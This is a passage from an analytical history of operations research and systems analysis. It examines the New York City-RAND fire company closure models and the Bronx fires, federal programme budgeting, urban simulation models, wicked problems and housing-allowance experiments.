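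An article in War on the Rocks goes further than Daddis, arguing that the body count was both accurate and the right thing to measure. Totals for the whole war give some support to the claim of accuracy. Vietnam's government said in 1995 that about 1.1 million communist fighters had died between 1954 and 1975, and the American tally from 1965 came to a little under a million. But the Vietnamese figure includes men who died of disease or in bombing where nobody counted them, and a total can be nearly right because uncounted soldiers offset civilians counted as soldiers. That kind of accuracy would not help anyone using the figures to judge a division or decide whether its tactics were working.

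Daddis's criticism needs some qualification, because attrition did supply a theory linking deaths to victory. The theory depended on two assumptions, that killing would not increase enemy recruitment and that the enemy could not choose when to fight. Enthoven's office tested the second in 1967 and found it false. Officials had the hamlet data to test something close to the first, by checking whether places became safer after air strikes. Robert Komer, who had run the American programme to win over the countryside, said in 1970 that full use of those data "may have to be left to the academic community".

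## Did the RAND fire models cause the Bronx fires?

RAND's models did not start the fires. Alarms in New York had nearly doubled before the city closed any fire companies on RAND's advice. But officials used the models to help choose which companies to close in the 1970s, and the test behind the models made crowded, poor districts such as the South Bronx look like the places where closures would do the least harm. The closures probably let more buildings burn, although nobody seems to have measured how many.

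After Mayor John Lindsay took office in 1966, his budget director wanted a research institute like RAND to work on the city's problems. When the Ford Foundation did not pay for one, he went to RAND, and the city and RAND set up the New York City-RAND Institute. Its fire project ran from January 1968 until the institute closed in September 1975. Green and Kolesar (2004) recount the project's history in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, partly from first-hand knowledge, because Kolesar was one of its analysts.

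Between 1963 and 1968, fire alarms rose from 116,000 to 227,000 a year, while the city's firefighting resources hardly grew. Some companies (crews of one engine or ladder truck) answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, nearly one an hour. The department wanted a modern communications system. The analysts began with that, but concluded that where the companies were and how many went to each alarm mattered more. Like the better-placed analysts of the Second World War, they stayed close to the work. They went to fires, slept in firehouses, sat beside the dispatchers, and spent months repairing five years of punch-card records that nobody had analysed.

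### Response time in place of lives

The project's first large product was a computer simulation that generated alarms in the pattern of real ones, sent out fire companies under a given rule, and recorded how quickly they arrived. The analysts could try a new rule, or remove a company, without endangering anyone.

The simulation could not count lives saved because nobody knew how much a minute's difference in response time affected deaths. *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (Carter and Ignall, 1970) discussed using "internal" measures of performance (response times and the share of time that companies were free) as proxies for "global" ones (deaths, injuries and damage). In a 1975 article quoted by Thomson (2012), the analysts presumed that quicker responses would save lives and property "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown".

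Nobody in the department knew how fast fire engines travelled either, so the team timed them. Firefighters threw some of the stopwatches against firehouse walls. The city's unions called the institute's staff anti-worker efficiency experts, a charge similar to those Taylor's men had faced.

### The square-root law

Kolesar had studied under Bernard Koopman, whose wartime theory of search made him wonder whether fire protection had a simple general law too. Edward Blum, who led the project, told him at once that distance was the square root of area. It took months to develop and test the idea. Kolesar and Blum (1973), in *Square Root Laws for the Fire Engine Response Distances*, checked it against theory, simulations and measurements:

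average distance = k × √(A / n)

Here A is the area of a district, n is the average number of companies free to answer, and k is a constant. If n companies share the district equally, each covers a patch of area A/n. The patch is about √(A/n) across, and the average trip length is proportional to that width.

The table compares two districts of the same area. The average trip in the thinly served one is a mile.

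| District | Companies free | Average trip | Increase if one company closes | Extra distance per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinly served, all 4 companies free | 4 | 1 mile | 15.5% | 817 feet |
| Densely served, all 16 companies free | 16 | 0.5 miles | 3.3% | 87 feet |
| Densely served, 8 of 16 companies busy | 8 | 0.71 miles | 6.9% | 258 feet |

Even with half its companies out, the dense district appears to lose much less from a closure. The increase in travel time can look smaller still, because an engine on a short trip never reaches its cruising speed. RAND's formula made the time for such trips proportional to the square root of the distance, so travelling 3.3 per cent farther would add only about 1.6 per cent to the time.

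Analysts used two models to turn this into recommendations. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), an extract from a 1998 book by two of the project's fiercest critics, describes both. The *allocation model* put neighbourhoods into seven classes of hazard, ranging from valuable commercial property to small frame houses, and estimated the average response time in each neighbourhood. A neighbourhood with quicker responses than others in its class was a candidate to lose a company. From 1975, the *firehouse-siting model* helped to choose which company to remove. Using a computerized map of firehouses and alarm boxes, analysts simulated removing companies one at a time and looked for the removal that left the lowest average travel time.

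### Why busy districts looked cheap to cut

When every company is free, closing one in the thinly served district adds 9.4 times as much to each trip as closing one in the dense district. Closing a company in the dense district therefore adds less total travel to fires, unless that district has more than 9.4 times as many fires. If half the dense district's companies are usually busy, the threshold falls to 3.2.

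Differences of that size did exist. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon who corresponded with the institute, wrote in a 1970 memorandum that one slum area had 13 times as many alarms per square mile as the city as a whole. Many alarms were false or trivial, so the ratio for serious fires may have been lower. Still, if the analysts had added up the extra travel over all fires, RAND's own proxy might have weighed against some of the cuts. The allocation model instead evened out response times between supposedly similar neighbourhoods, so quick responses counted against a neighbourhood even if it had far more fires than the others. The siting model could give more weight to busier alarm boxes, but only after the allocation model had picked the area.

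RAND's economists had called this the criterion problem when they criticized Paxson's bomber study. In 1976 Kenneth Rider, one of the fire analysts, published a model that let managers choose how to balance the lowest average time for the city against equal times across districts. Most of the disputed closures had happened by then.

The calculation also assumes that closing a company does not increase the number that are usually busy. Suppose that eight of the dense district's 16 companies are usually busy and the district closes one, leaving seven free. If slower responses let fires grow until nine companies are usually busy, only six remain free, and the average trip is 15.5 per cent longer than before the closure, the same increase as in the thinly served district.

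Thomson offers a reason why the districts with the quickest responses also lost the most fire companies. When the department had money, it put new companies where the fires were, which shortened the trips there. When money ran out, the short trips made those companies look unnecessary. Thomson found the same pattern in the six closures of 2003 and the 20 more that the department proposed in 2011. Of these 26 companies, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

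### How many companies closed?

The first cuts came in November 1972. According to the project's own account, *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* (1975), the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently moved seven. The journalist Joe Flood, in an article reposted as SysCoI's *Why the Bronx burned (Joe Flood 2010)* (2019), wrote that RAND recommended closing 13 companies and opening seven. These are probably the same changes, with each of the seven moves counted as both a closing and an opening.

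Later totals are harder to match. The critic Rodrick Wallace gives a higher figure than most in *A Synergism of Plagues* (1988). Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, a relative of the fire chief John O'Hagan, gives another in *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, her rebuttal of Flood's book *The Fires* (2010).

| Source | Period | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Kolesar | to 1978 | Company locations closed | 24 |
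| Green and Kolesar | to 1978 | Companies permanently disbanded | 10 |
| Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, cited by Thomson | 1972–75 | Companies cut | 35 |
| Wallace | 1972–76 | Units disbanded or moved out of high-fire areas | about 50 |
| Wolfe | 1965–77 | Companies disbanded | 28 |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a closure. Some busy firehouses had a "second section", a backup crew with its own engine or ladder truck. In 1972 the department disbanded the second section of Ladder Company 27 in the Bronx and used it to form Ladder Company 58 at the same address. A list of disbanded companies would include the second section, although its crew had not left. Wolfe also leaves out 45 disbanded special units, such as squads and fireboats, and other counts may include some of them.

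Wolfe's figures show the Bronx gaining ten companies and losing five, but they begin in 1965, so they include companies that the city added in the late 1960s in response to the rise in fires. They can't show whether the borough had enough companies after 1972.

The count of ten permanent disbandments is the least useful figure for judging the effect on fires, because it leaves out companies that moved. A company that moved from the South Bronx to Staten Island still existed but could no longer help with a fire in the South Bronx. Green and Kolesar's count of 24 closed locations comes closer to measuring what residents lost. The figure of 35 could also be fair if it includes every relocation and second section.

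### The Wallaces' criticisms

Wallace and Wallace think the decisive error came in 1969, when the project chose to measure response times and availability instead of damage, injuries and deaths. Response time in the models ended when a company reached the alarm box. Getting water onto the fire could take another two to ten minutes, and it took longest in crowded tenements, where a fire could also do the most harm. Two neighbourhoods with the same response time could therefore have very different levels of protection.

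They also found weaknesses in the data. In early runs of the allocation model, the analysts assumed that every company travelled at 20 miles an hour and that each alarm drew two engines and two ladder trucks, although the standard response was three engines and two ladders. The analysts later timed about 2,000 trips, but by only 15 units, none of them engines and 11 of them in Lower Manhattan. The hazard classes were so broad that Riverdale, in the Bronx, was grouped with Astoria, in Queens, although their housing and population density were quite different.

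Averaging the number of free fire companies caused another problem. Suppose 14 companies are free half the time and only two the other half. The average is eight, but the average trip is 38 per cent longer than the square-root law gives for eight free companies, because trips lengthen more at busy times than they shorten at quiet times. RAND reduced this error by calculating peak and off-peak hours separately, but that would not have removed it on the worst nights, when the South Bronx most needed help.

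The travel-time estimates seem to have been better than the sample would suggest. Green and Kolesar report that analysts confirmed the formula in other cities, and Wolfe says that satellite tracking recently confirmed it in New York. The Wallaces also complained that the project tested its simple models only against its own simulation. Ignall, Kolesar and Walker defend that use of a simulation in *Using simulation to develop and validate analytic models* as a way to find out how good an approximation a simple model is. This is a sensible way to test travel-time calculations, but it can't test whether response time was a good proxy for fire damage, since the simulation used the same proxy.

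Edward Ignall, one of the modellers, saw this gap. In 1972 or 1973 he wrote a memo asking what a minute of response time was worth. He proposed comparing property damage with the distance companies had travelled, using fire records from 1968 and 1969, and testing the result on records from the next two years. He warned that some fires grow faster than others and that people discover some late, which "can cripple a naive approach". Wallace and Wallace present the memo as proof that the staff knew their work was bad and unethical. It seems more like an analyst's attempt to do the missing check, though the department kept closing companies without the answer.

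The dispute reached the journal *Management Science* in 1980, after the journal published a paper by Jan Chaiken, another of the modellers, on other cities' use of such models. Wallace and Wallace (1980) wrote in *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models* that the paper's publication raised "serious questions of professional responsibility and competence". The modellers replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that the Wallaces were repeating allegations they had made for more than three years, and that Chaiken's paper barely mentioned New York.

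### Did fires spread because of the cuts?

Wallace argues that fire behaved like a contagious disease. When a building burns, its families have to move into nearby flats, which become overcrowded. The extra people in these old buildings add cooking, rubbish and load on bad wiring, which makes fires more likely. Landlords who see the damage stop maintaining their buildings or abandon them. On this account, a fire service that keeps fires small works like an immunization programme, and cutting it can start an epidemic.

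The timing gives him some support. His index of fire damage levelled off between 1968 and 1972, when the city opened about 20 companies in the worst districts, and rose again after the cuts began. From 1972 to 1976, the hours that engine companies spent at building fires rose 43 per cent, from 44,000 to 63,000.

Those hours overstate the growth in fires if each fire took longer to put out, which may well have happened. Wallace himself says the city cut the number of firefighters in each company by 20 to 25 per cent in the same years. He also compares one city before and after a change, while its economy and housing were getting worse for other reasons.

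Wolfe points out that 310 civilians died in fires in 1970 and 245 in 1975, after several rounds of closures. That counts against the claim that the cuts led to a large rise in deaths across the city. But it doesn't settle whether the models caused the fires, because people were also leaving the districts that burned, and a city can lose thousands of homes while fewer people die.

RAND influenced dispatching as well as the closures. Under *adaptive response*, which also began in November 1972, dispatchers in high-fire areas sent fewer companies to alarms that were less likely to be serious. This kept other companies free, and Green and Kolesar credit it with relieving overworked crews in the Bronx and Brooklyn. But when dispatchers misjudged a serious fire, the first response was smaller. New alarm boxes with microphones made such mistakes more likely. If nobody spoke, dispatchers sent one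 engine, and Wallace and Wallace say that callers often left before a dispatcher answered or could not make themselves heard over the traffic.

### O'Hagan, City Hall and the courts

According to Wolfe, Flood's book accuses O'Hagan, who was chief and later also commissioner, of using faulty RAND studies as cover for pleasing mayors and property developers and punishing his opponents. Flood also thought that response time was a mediocre measure, and that RAND chose it because it was easy to quantify. Measuring what is easy to measure is the first step of Yankelovich's fallacy.

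Wolfe is partisan, but some of her objections are strong. She says Flood cites no internal document showing how O'Hagan made any decision and relies heavily on the recollections of union officials and men who were junior at the time. She also checked one of his most striking claims, that a Bronx census tract had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980. Census records show that the tract had 836 homes, not buildings, in 1970 and 1,009 homes by 1980.

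She is less convincing when she separates RAND from the closures by saying its staff were not in the room. *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974), a RAND report, states that recent changes in the number and location of companies rested partly on its analysis. Green and Kolesar call the models influential but add that some of the other considerations were openly political. Wallace overstates RAND's role in claiming that the institute had overall management of the department.

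Firefighters' unions and residents sued to stop the closures, and Green and Kolesar write that the strong analysis behind the decisions helped the city defeat the lawsuits. Few residents of Brownsville or the South Bronx could have afforded a rival analysis. According to Wallace and Wallace, some mixed neighbourhoods found experts to challenge the later closures, and the only companies the city reopened were ones closed in those later rounds.

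The analysts noticed that fires and false alarms peaked in the evening, while the number of companies on duty stayed the same all day. They drew up several plans to put more crews on duty at the busiest hours, but the firefighters' union defeated every one. Extra crews at those hours might have helped the South Bronx more than any other proposal. The city saved money by closing companies but did not get the extra evening crews.

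### Why the fire department used the models

Kolesar (2012), in *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, credits both technical and non-technical factors with the project's high impact. His earlier paper with Green describes a stable team of about half a dozen analysts who worked on the same problems for six years while managers protected them from city politics. O'Hagan saw the analysts as allies who could advance his own plans. The institute's first police project had no such ally, and the department stopped funding it after a year.

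Simplicity also helped, as the siting model was the simplest the team built and lasted the longest. The more elegant mathematics mostly dealt with small tactical questions, and Green and Kolesar describe it as partly a reward for academics who needed publications. The project cost about $500,000 a year, less than running a single fire company, and the 1972 changes saved about $5 million a year.

The fire department also kept using a model that its staff no longer fully understood. It had set up its own operations research division in 1974, but when Mayor Michael Bloomberg closed six firehouses in 2003, nobody running the siting model had training in operations research. The program had lost its ability to give more weight to places with more fires, and nobody understood the old code well enough to restore it, so the analysts made rough adjustments by hand. Although the program treated quiet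 and busy alarm boxes alike, it could still produce an average response time for the City Council to debate.

### Fires for insurance

In *Born in Flames* (2025), the historian Bench Ansfield argues instead that landlords set the most destructive fires to collect insurance, in a wave that Temple University (2025) dates from 1968 to the early 1980s. The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?* quotes Ansfield as blaming "a landlord impelled by the market and guided by the state". According to Dissent's *The Bronx Still Burns*, Ansfield shows that most experts in the 1970s had blamed the residents. The institute did too, if Wallace and Wallace describe its papers correctly. In one document it sent to Moynihan, it attributed many fires to the behaviour of people in slums and never mentioned arson by landlords.

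The government played a part through insurance. Private insurers had been leaving poor urban districts, and in 1968 Congress authorized FAIR plans, which insured owners whom those insurers had turned down. Urban Omnibus' *Fighting Fire* (2025) describes the "insurance gap" that followed, between high payouts and falling building values. Suppose a landlord expects a building to bring in $4,000 a year for six more years. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the building is worth about $17,400 to him. If it is insured for $50,000, a fire leaves him about $32,600 better off, unless somebody proves that he set it.

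In *The Bronx Is Burning*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, Ellen, Hartley and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the damage. Records of individual policies are scarce, so they used old city directories to find the neighbourhoods that insurance offices had left between 1940 and 1967, where owners were most likely to need a FAIR plan. They then followed about 6,000 census tracts (small statistical districts) in 26 cities from 1950 to 1990.

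Their method combines three comparisons: before and after 1968, between neighbourhoods that insurers had left and others in the same city, and between states with early FAIR plans and states without them. Suppose, for example, that after 1968 the neighbourhoods that insurers had left each lost 300 more old homes than other neighbourhoods in states with plans, but only 30 more in states without them. The estimated effect of the plans would be the difference, 270 homes per neighbourhood.

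The estimated loss was 313 pre-war homes per tract, or 29.8 per cent of the 1950 average. Several checks support this estimate. Losses were large among rented homes and small among owner-occupied ones, as expected if landlords were responding to payouts. When Ellen and colleagues repeated the analysis using the departure of law firms, they found no effect. The main result also held when they left out each city in turn, so New York's fire service cuts can't explain it.

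A separate comparison of 43 cities found 32 per cent more building fires after 1968 in states with early insurance plans, after allowing for each city's own trend. The range of uncertainty is about 4 to 68 per cent. The study applies its estimate to New York and attributes about 13,000 extra fires there in 1978 to the plans. The fire department's reports, as Wolfe gives them, show 44,670 building fires that year, so the plans might account for a little under a third of them.

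This is better evidence than either side has about the closures, but only about 4 per cent of the tracts, some 240, were both in states without plans and in neighbourhoods that insurers had left, so one side of the comparison rests on few places. The fire figures also combine arson with accidents and neglect, such as when a landlord stops repairing the wiring because he is well insured. In 1978 the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, found no conclusive evidence that the plans encouraged arson. Ellen and colleagues' findings make it likely that the plans destroyed housing, but they can't show who set the fires.

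Wallace and Wallace answer the arson theory in general by arguing that proven arson never accounted for more than a small proportion of fires. This argument is weak because fire marshals investigated few fires. Wolfe reports that marshals found arson in 3,600 to 4,600 fires a year from 1972 to 1977, which would be 7 to 9 per cent of the building fires in 1977. A senior chief estimated that the share would have been 25 to 40 per cent if marshals had investigated every fire. His estimate may be too high, and it includes fires set by tenants, teenagers and thieves. Even if it is correct, most building fires would have had some other cause. Ansfield could still be right about the most destructive fires, because one fire that guts an apartment block destroys more homes than dozens of kitchen fires.

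### What the models contributed

The causes of individual fires included overcrowding, bad wiring, neglect and arson, and insurance gave owners a reason to neglect or burn their buildings. In 1975 about 70 per cent of the Bronx's 13,738 building fires were in buildings that were occupied, or partly occupied and in good condition, so abandoned buildings were only part of the problem. The RAND models did not create these conditions, and the rise in alarms began years before the closures or the FAIR plans.

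The outcome of a fire, once it had started, depended partly on the fire service, and the closures were one of several cuts to that service. Fire department staffing fell from 14,700 in 1970 to 10,200 in 1976, by Wallace's figures, and crews became smaller throughout the city. Smaller crews take longer to get hoses up a tenement staircase, however quickly they arrive. Wolfe estimates that the department lost 19 per cent of its staff during the fiscal crisis but only 7 per cent of its companies. The siting and allocation models did not decide how many firefighters the city could afford.

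Neither the cuts nor insurance explains the decline in fires very well. Building fires in the city fell from 56,810 in 1976 to 44,670 in 1978, although the city had kept most of the cuts and regulators did not tighten the FAIR plans until 1980. Wallace thinks fires declined because the most vulnerable housing had already burned. The landlords in Ansfield's account would also have run out of buildings that were worth more burned than standing.

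The models mainly influenced which neighbourhoods lost fire companies. The mayor's office asked the department for closures in 1974 to save money, so some companies would have closed anyway, and without the models the city might still have taken them from people with little political power. But if the city had judged closures by fire damage, it would have started with the districts where losing a company would add least to that damage. It might have closed more companies in quiet parts of Queens or Manhattan, where residents would have waited longer for an engine but seldom needed one.

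## Why did systems analysis disappoint in cities and social policy?

Systems analysis disappointed in cities partly because people disagreed about what a policy should achieve. A landlord, a tenant and a mayor may want different things for the same street, whereas RAND's analysts and the Air Force both wanted to destroy the target, though they argued over how to measure a bomber's effect. The models also needed more knowledge of housing, jobs and crime than anyone had.

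Hopes for systems analysis were high at first. According to the historian Alexander von Hoffman, excitement over the missile and space programmes inspired urban policy in the 1960s, and riots and the apparent failure of older programmes also encouraged officials to give residents a part in new ones. In late 1964 California invited aerospace companies to study the state's problems, and four won contracts of about $100,000 each. Lockheed studied information systems, North American Aviation transport, Aerojet-General waste, and Space-General crime.

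Ida Hoos, a sociologist at Berkeley, followed projects like these and criticized them sharply in *Systems Analysis in Public Policy* (1972). She argued that the engineers knew little about the fields they entered, that they drew the boundaries of a "system" to suit their methods and data, and that the officials who hired them could not judge the results. A study of crime based on arrest records, for example, leaves out offenders the police never caught, such as an embezzler nobody suspected. Analysts could learn about a field, as RAND's fire analysts did by sleeping in firehouses, but the choice of boundaries was harder to correct because it partly determined whose losses counted.

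### Johnson's order

President Johnson extended the Pentagon's planning, programming and budgeting system to civilian agencies on 25 August 1965. In his *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads* (Johnson, 1965), he promised that the system would identify national goals "with precision", pick out the most urgent, find the cheapest ways of reaching them, project costs several years ahead and measure results. He compared the change to trading old cannon for new missiles, but warned his cabinet that no system could make decisions for them. *PPBS comes to Washington* (Held, 1966) reported that agencies first used the system in May 1966, so they had about nine months to prepare.

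It was hard to state a programme's goal precisely when it had several. Congress set up the national school lunch programme in 1946 both to feed children and to give farmers a market. An analyst who classified it as a nutrition programme would look for the healthiest cheap meal, while one who classified it as farm support would look for whatever farmers couldn't sell.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky became the system's best-known critic. In *PPBS* (1967), he distinguished "pure efficiency", meeting a fixed objective at the lowest cost, from "mixed efficiency", in which the analyst alters the objective to suit the resources. Suppose a city wants to house 1,000 families as cheaply as possible. An analyst who replies that the last 400 would cost too much, and recommends housing 600, has made a choice that voters might expect the council to make.

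Wildavsky also thought that traditional budgets made agreement easier because politicians could bargain over sums of money without settling their policy differences. Two councillors may disagree about whether the police exist mainly to catch criminals or to keep order, yet both may vote for 50 more officers. If the budget had to list the officers under one of those purposes, the councillors would start arguing about the purpose again.

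In 1969 he declared that nobody knew how to do programme budgeting. Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* (2020) quotes a later article in which he argued that people could not trace causes and consequences through every important area of policy, and that the system made errors harder to correct. For example, if a city's budget simply pays for nurses, the health department can close a clinic that does little good and send its staff elsewhere. If the money belongs to a clinic programme with its own objective, dropping the objective means dropping the organization too, and its managers will fight for both.

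In June 1971 the Office of Management and Budget stopped requiring agencies to submit the system's plans and studies, partly because the system had been badly administered. *Performance Budgeting*, a 1997 review by the GAO, Congress's auditors, found that agencies had developed their plans in isolation from Congress, which controlled the money, and had often refused its requests for information about the alternatives they had considered. The new programme categories also did not match the accounts in which Congress voted funds, and converting between them was too cumbersome.

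Harry Havens, who had worked in the budget office throughout and helped to run the system, agreed in *Looking Back at PPBS* (1977) that planners had shut out the staff who understood budgets. But he denied that the system had simply died, since budget staff went on comparing costs, benefits and later years' spending as part of their ordinary work after the instructions lapsed. Havens had some reason to defend the system, but his account is compatible with Wildavsky's, who had called his 1969 article "Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS" and objected mainly to the attempt to analyse everything at once. *NOAA's Resurrection of Program Budgeting* reports that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration revived programme budgeting decades later and ran into similar difficulties, so the rushed start in 1965 can't be the whole explanation.

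### Two renewal models

In the early 1960s the federal government paid cities to draw up long-range renewal plans. San Francisco hired the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, which built a computer model of the city's housing. The model sorted homes and households into types and, in two-year steps, matched households to homes they could afford. It raised rents where demand exceeded supply, then estimated which owners would renovate, convert or build. Pittsburgh's consultants planned a broader model that would link the local economy to where people lived and worked, but they apparently never got its parts working together.

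Garry Brewer, a political scientist at RAND, studied both projects in *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and the Consultant* (1973). According to *Problems in Urban Modeling* (DeLeon, 1973), Brewer judged them on theoretical, technical, ethical and pragmatic grounds. They did worst on pragmatic grounds because neither city's planners got a tool they could use to make decisions. The consultants had promised more than they could deliver, and officials eager for federal money had little reason to question the promises. Brewer had already complained in *Evaluation and Innovation in Urban Research* (1970) that people defended social simulation by citing what it could do in principle, without honestly examining what it had done in practice.

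Models of this kind were also sensitive to small errors, because a housing shortage is a small difference between two large numbers, homes and households. Suppose a city has 300,000 homes and 294,000 households, which leaves 6,000 homes empty. If the model counts 2 per cent too few homes, it shows no vacancies. It then raises rents, predicts a wave of building, and carries these errors into the next two-year step.

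### Forrester's city

Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had invented an early form of computer memory, built a more abstract model. His *Urban Dynamics* (1969) simulated 250 years of an imaginary city with a fixed area of land, three kinds of business, three kinds of housing and three classes of people. He drew on conversations with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, and others who knew cities well, but did not fit the model to data from any real city.

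In Forrester's model, people move to the city when it becomes more attractive than the world outside. If the government builds cheap housing, more poor people arrive than there are jobs for them. The housing also takes land that businesses could have used, and rising taxes drive firms away. Conditions worsen until the city is no more attractive than anywhere else. In the model, demolishing 5 per cent of the city's slum housing each year and encouraging new businesses revived it.

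Critics disputed both the assumptions of Forrester's model and its test of success. The modelled city had no suburbs, and the world outside could supply or absorb any number of people without changing. The physicist Leo Kadanoff objected that policies which looked good for one city could look different for the nation, a problem RAND's economists would have recognized as suboptimization. Suppose 30,000 of a city's 100,000 residents are poor, and demolition leads 10,000 of them to leave. The city's poverty rate falls from 30 to 22 per cent, but the country has as many poor people as before, and 10,000 of them have lost their homes.

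Forrester's defenders answered that a mayor controls only one city and that an unusually attractive city will draw newcomers. Both points are reasonable, and his warning that housing can crowd out jobs was worth testing. But he set the size of each effect by his own judgement, so the model could calculate the consequences of his beliefs about cities but could not show that those beliefs were true. He did publish his equations, so critics could change the assumptions and rerun the model.

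### Lee's seven faults

In "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" (1973), the planner Douglass Lee gave seven reasons why large urban models had failed:

| Lee's name for the fault | What he meant |
|---|---|
| Hypercomprehensiveness | The models tried to reproduce too much of the city and serve too many purposes |
| Grossness | The results were too coarse for the decisions officials faced |
| Hungriness | The models needed more data than cities could supply |
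| Wrongheadedness | The equations implied behaviour that the modellers hadn't intended |
| Complicatedness | Too many parts interacted for anyone to trace an error |
| Mechanicalness | Rounding and step-by-step calculation on a computer added errors |
| Expensiveness | The models cost far more than their results were worth |

More computing power and better records could reduce some of these faults, but they do little to fix a model whose equations are wrong, and may tempt its builders to add more equations. Lee advised planners to start from a particular policy problem and build only very simple models. New York's firehouse-siting model, the simplest its team produced, lasted longest. Orchard-Hays's *On Complaints About Applying Models Effectively* cites US government surveys in which sponsors and users complained that they could not make proper use of large models built by contractors.

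### Wicked problems

Lee's advice assumes that planners can say what the problem is. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, thought that this was the hardest part. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, called most problems of public policy "wicked", by which they meant tricky or stubborn, and contrasted them with "tame" ones such as solving an equation or finding checkmate in five moves. Their ten properties of wicked problems support three claims:

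| Claim | Properties |
|---|---|
| No agreed definition | There is no definitive statement of the problem and no complete list of possible solutions. Each problem is a symptom of another, and the explanation people choose determines the remedy. |
| No test of success | Nothing in the problem tells planners when to stop. Solutions are better or worse, not true or false, and their consequences continue indefinitely. |
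| No free trials | Every attempt leaves lasting effects. Each problem is essentially unique, and planners are responsible for the harm they do. |

Street crime illustrates all three. People blame it on too few police, too many police, too many guns, bad laws or lack of opportunity, and each explanation points to a different remedy. A government could reduce recorded crime by repealing some of the laws that define it.

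Arrest and crime figures alone cannot settle whether a policing policy worked. Suppose a city hires more police, and both arrests and offences rise, though offences rise more slowly than the economy grows. The police chief can cite the arrests, and his critics can cite the offences. The mayor can claim that crime would have risen faster without the new officers, or that the policy needs more time. Some of the rise in offences may also come from the additional officers recording crimes that residents had never bothered to report.

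A city also cannot completely undo a policy it has tried. If the police spend two years searching young men in one district and then stop, some of those men will still have criminal records, and their neighbours may still distrust the police. A policy that succeeds in one city may also fail in another with different laws, housing or gangs.

Rittel and Webber argued that an optimization model needs a list of permitted options, a set of constraints and a measure of performance, and that choosing these is the difficult part of a wicked problem. They wrote that the methods of operations research become usable only "after the problem has already been tamed." Coastal Command's problem had been fairly tame from the start, because everyone agreed that a sunk U-boat was a success.

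They also doubted that small steps, which Wildavsky preferred, would avoid the difficulty. Computerizing an office may make it cheaper to run but harder to reorganize, because the staff who control the information gain power and the system is expensive to change. A modest improvement can therefore make a larger one harder. They wanted planners to work out the problem through argument with the people involved, but said little about how.

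### How wicked is a problem?

While Rittel and Webber were publishing their article, the police in Kansas City were testing part of the claim about police numbers, which the two thought nobody could test decisively. For a year from October 1972, the police divided 15 patrol areas into three groups of five. They entered the first group only to answer calls, patrolled the second as usual, and patrolled the third at two or three times the usual level. Crime and residents' fear of it hardly differed between the groups. With so few areas in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and it tested patrols by car, not the size of the whole force, but it still gave the city better evidence than an argument over arrest figures.

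In 2017 the policy researchers John Alford and Brian Head argued that some problems are more wicked than others. They separated how hard a problem is to understand from how sharply the people involved disagree. If burglaries have doubled and experts don't know why, more research would help, since everyone already wants fewer burglaries. But everyone may understand what legalizing a drug would do to arrests and still disagree about whether to do it, and that disagreement needs negotiation or a vote.

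Alford and Head also objected that treating wicked problems as impenetrable masses encourages people to demand a complete solution or give up. An official who has failed to reduce crime can call the problem "wicked" as an excuse, since nobody blames him for failing to solve an impossible problem. Rittel and Webber did not recommend inaction, and their claim about lasting effects is an argument against it, because a robbery the police fail to prevent also leaves traces that nobody can undo.

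Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe went further in 2019 and rejected the concept of wicked problems. They thought that contrasting wicked problems with tame ones relied on too tidy a picture of science, and proposed describing problems by the political distance between the people involved. Vermaas defends more of the original argument in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, which argues that the dilemmas arise from existing institutions, so better methods alone will not resolve them, and that governments should treat public opposition as a chance to learn.

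The critics are right that "wicked" is too blunt a label for a whole problem. It is more useful as a warning about particular parts of a problem, such as the choice of what to measure.

### The housing-allowance experiments

In the 1970s the federal government tested giving poor families money for housing instead of building homes for them. Opponents feared that landlords would raise rents and pocket the allowance. RAND ran a trial in and around Green Bay, Wisconsin, where housing was scarce, and South Bend, Indiana, which had many empty homes. Every eligible household in each area could join, so that the trial would affect the whole local market.

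The allowances hardly raised rents in either place, partly because they added little to total spending on rent. If one household in ten receives $80 a month, rents average $150, and each recipient spends a quarter of the allowance on better housing, total spending on rent rises by only 1.3 per cent. Landlords can meet much of that demand by making repairs. RAND had no matching areas without allowances, so it compared rents with trends elsewhere, but finding the same result in two such different markets made it more convincing.

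A second trial, in Pittsburgh and Phoenix, randomly assigned families to different kinds of allowance. Families who could spend the money freely put only a small part of it into better housing. When the government required homes to meet minimum standards, fewer families took part, especially among those living in the worst conditions.

These trials helped because they tested how landlords and tenants would behave, which both sides of the debate wanted to know. Supporters and opponents agreed that a jump in rents would count against allowances, and researchers could measure rents directly instead of simulating a whole city or guessing how its landlords would react. The trials also limited how many people would suffer if the idea turned out badly.

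Congress created a large programme of rent subsidies in 1974, before the main results of the trials were available, though the findings later informed the housing vouchers of the 1980s. The trials also left disagreement about what a housing allowance was for. If families given a free choice spend most of the allowance on other things, one official may conclude that the government should give them cash, and another that it should insist on better housing.

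## Why did some operations researchers turn against optimization in the 1970s?

Some operations researchers thought their profession had begun to choose problems to suit its mathematics, and that the decisions managers found hardest were too entangled for a model to optimize. The harshest critic was Russell Ackoff, an American who had helped establish operations research in universities. His argument fits company strategy better than repeated tasks such as selling airline seats, where optimization later had some of its greatest successes.

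### From the field to the journals

Ackoff had studied architecture and philosophy. In 1951 he joined the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland, where he helped set up one of the world's first departments of operations research. He co-wrote one of the first textbooks and was president of the American professional society in 1956 and 1957. National habits already differed at a 1957 conference in Oxford, where American speakers focused on refining techniques and studying large systems and British speakers on practical cases, according to a report in *The Economist* quoted in INFORMS's *Memories of Russ Ackoff (1919-2009)* (2009).

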